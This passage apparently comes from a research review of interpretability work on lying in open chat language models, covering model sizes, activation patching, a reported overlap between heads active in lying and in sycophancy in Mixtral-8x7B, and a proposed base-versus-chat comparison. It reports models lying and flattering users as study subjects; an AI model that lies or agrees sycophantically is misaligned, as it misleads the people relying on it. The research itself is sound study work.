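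The models are mostly open chat models with between 2 and about 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues used three models with 4 to 8 billion, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* covers models with 3 to 32 billion. Campbell and colleagues patched a 70-billion-parameter model because its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions lied poorly. Most of these models process every token with all their weights, but Mixtral-8x7B sends each token through only some of its MLPs. In that model, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found a large overlap between the heads active in lying and those active in sycophancy.

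Comparisons between base and chat models are rarer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared how well truth probes transfer in the two kinds, but the patching experiments in the table don't compare a base model with its chat version. Base models often ignore instructions, so researchers would have to show them written examples of honest speakers, liars and people using a reversed code. If patching the late layers affected lies more than reversals in the chat version but not in the base model, chat training would be the likely source of the difference. If the difference also appeared in the base model, next-token training alone would be enough to produce it.
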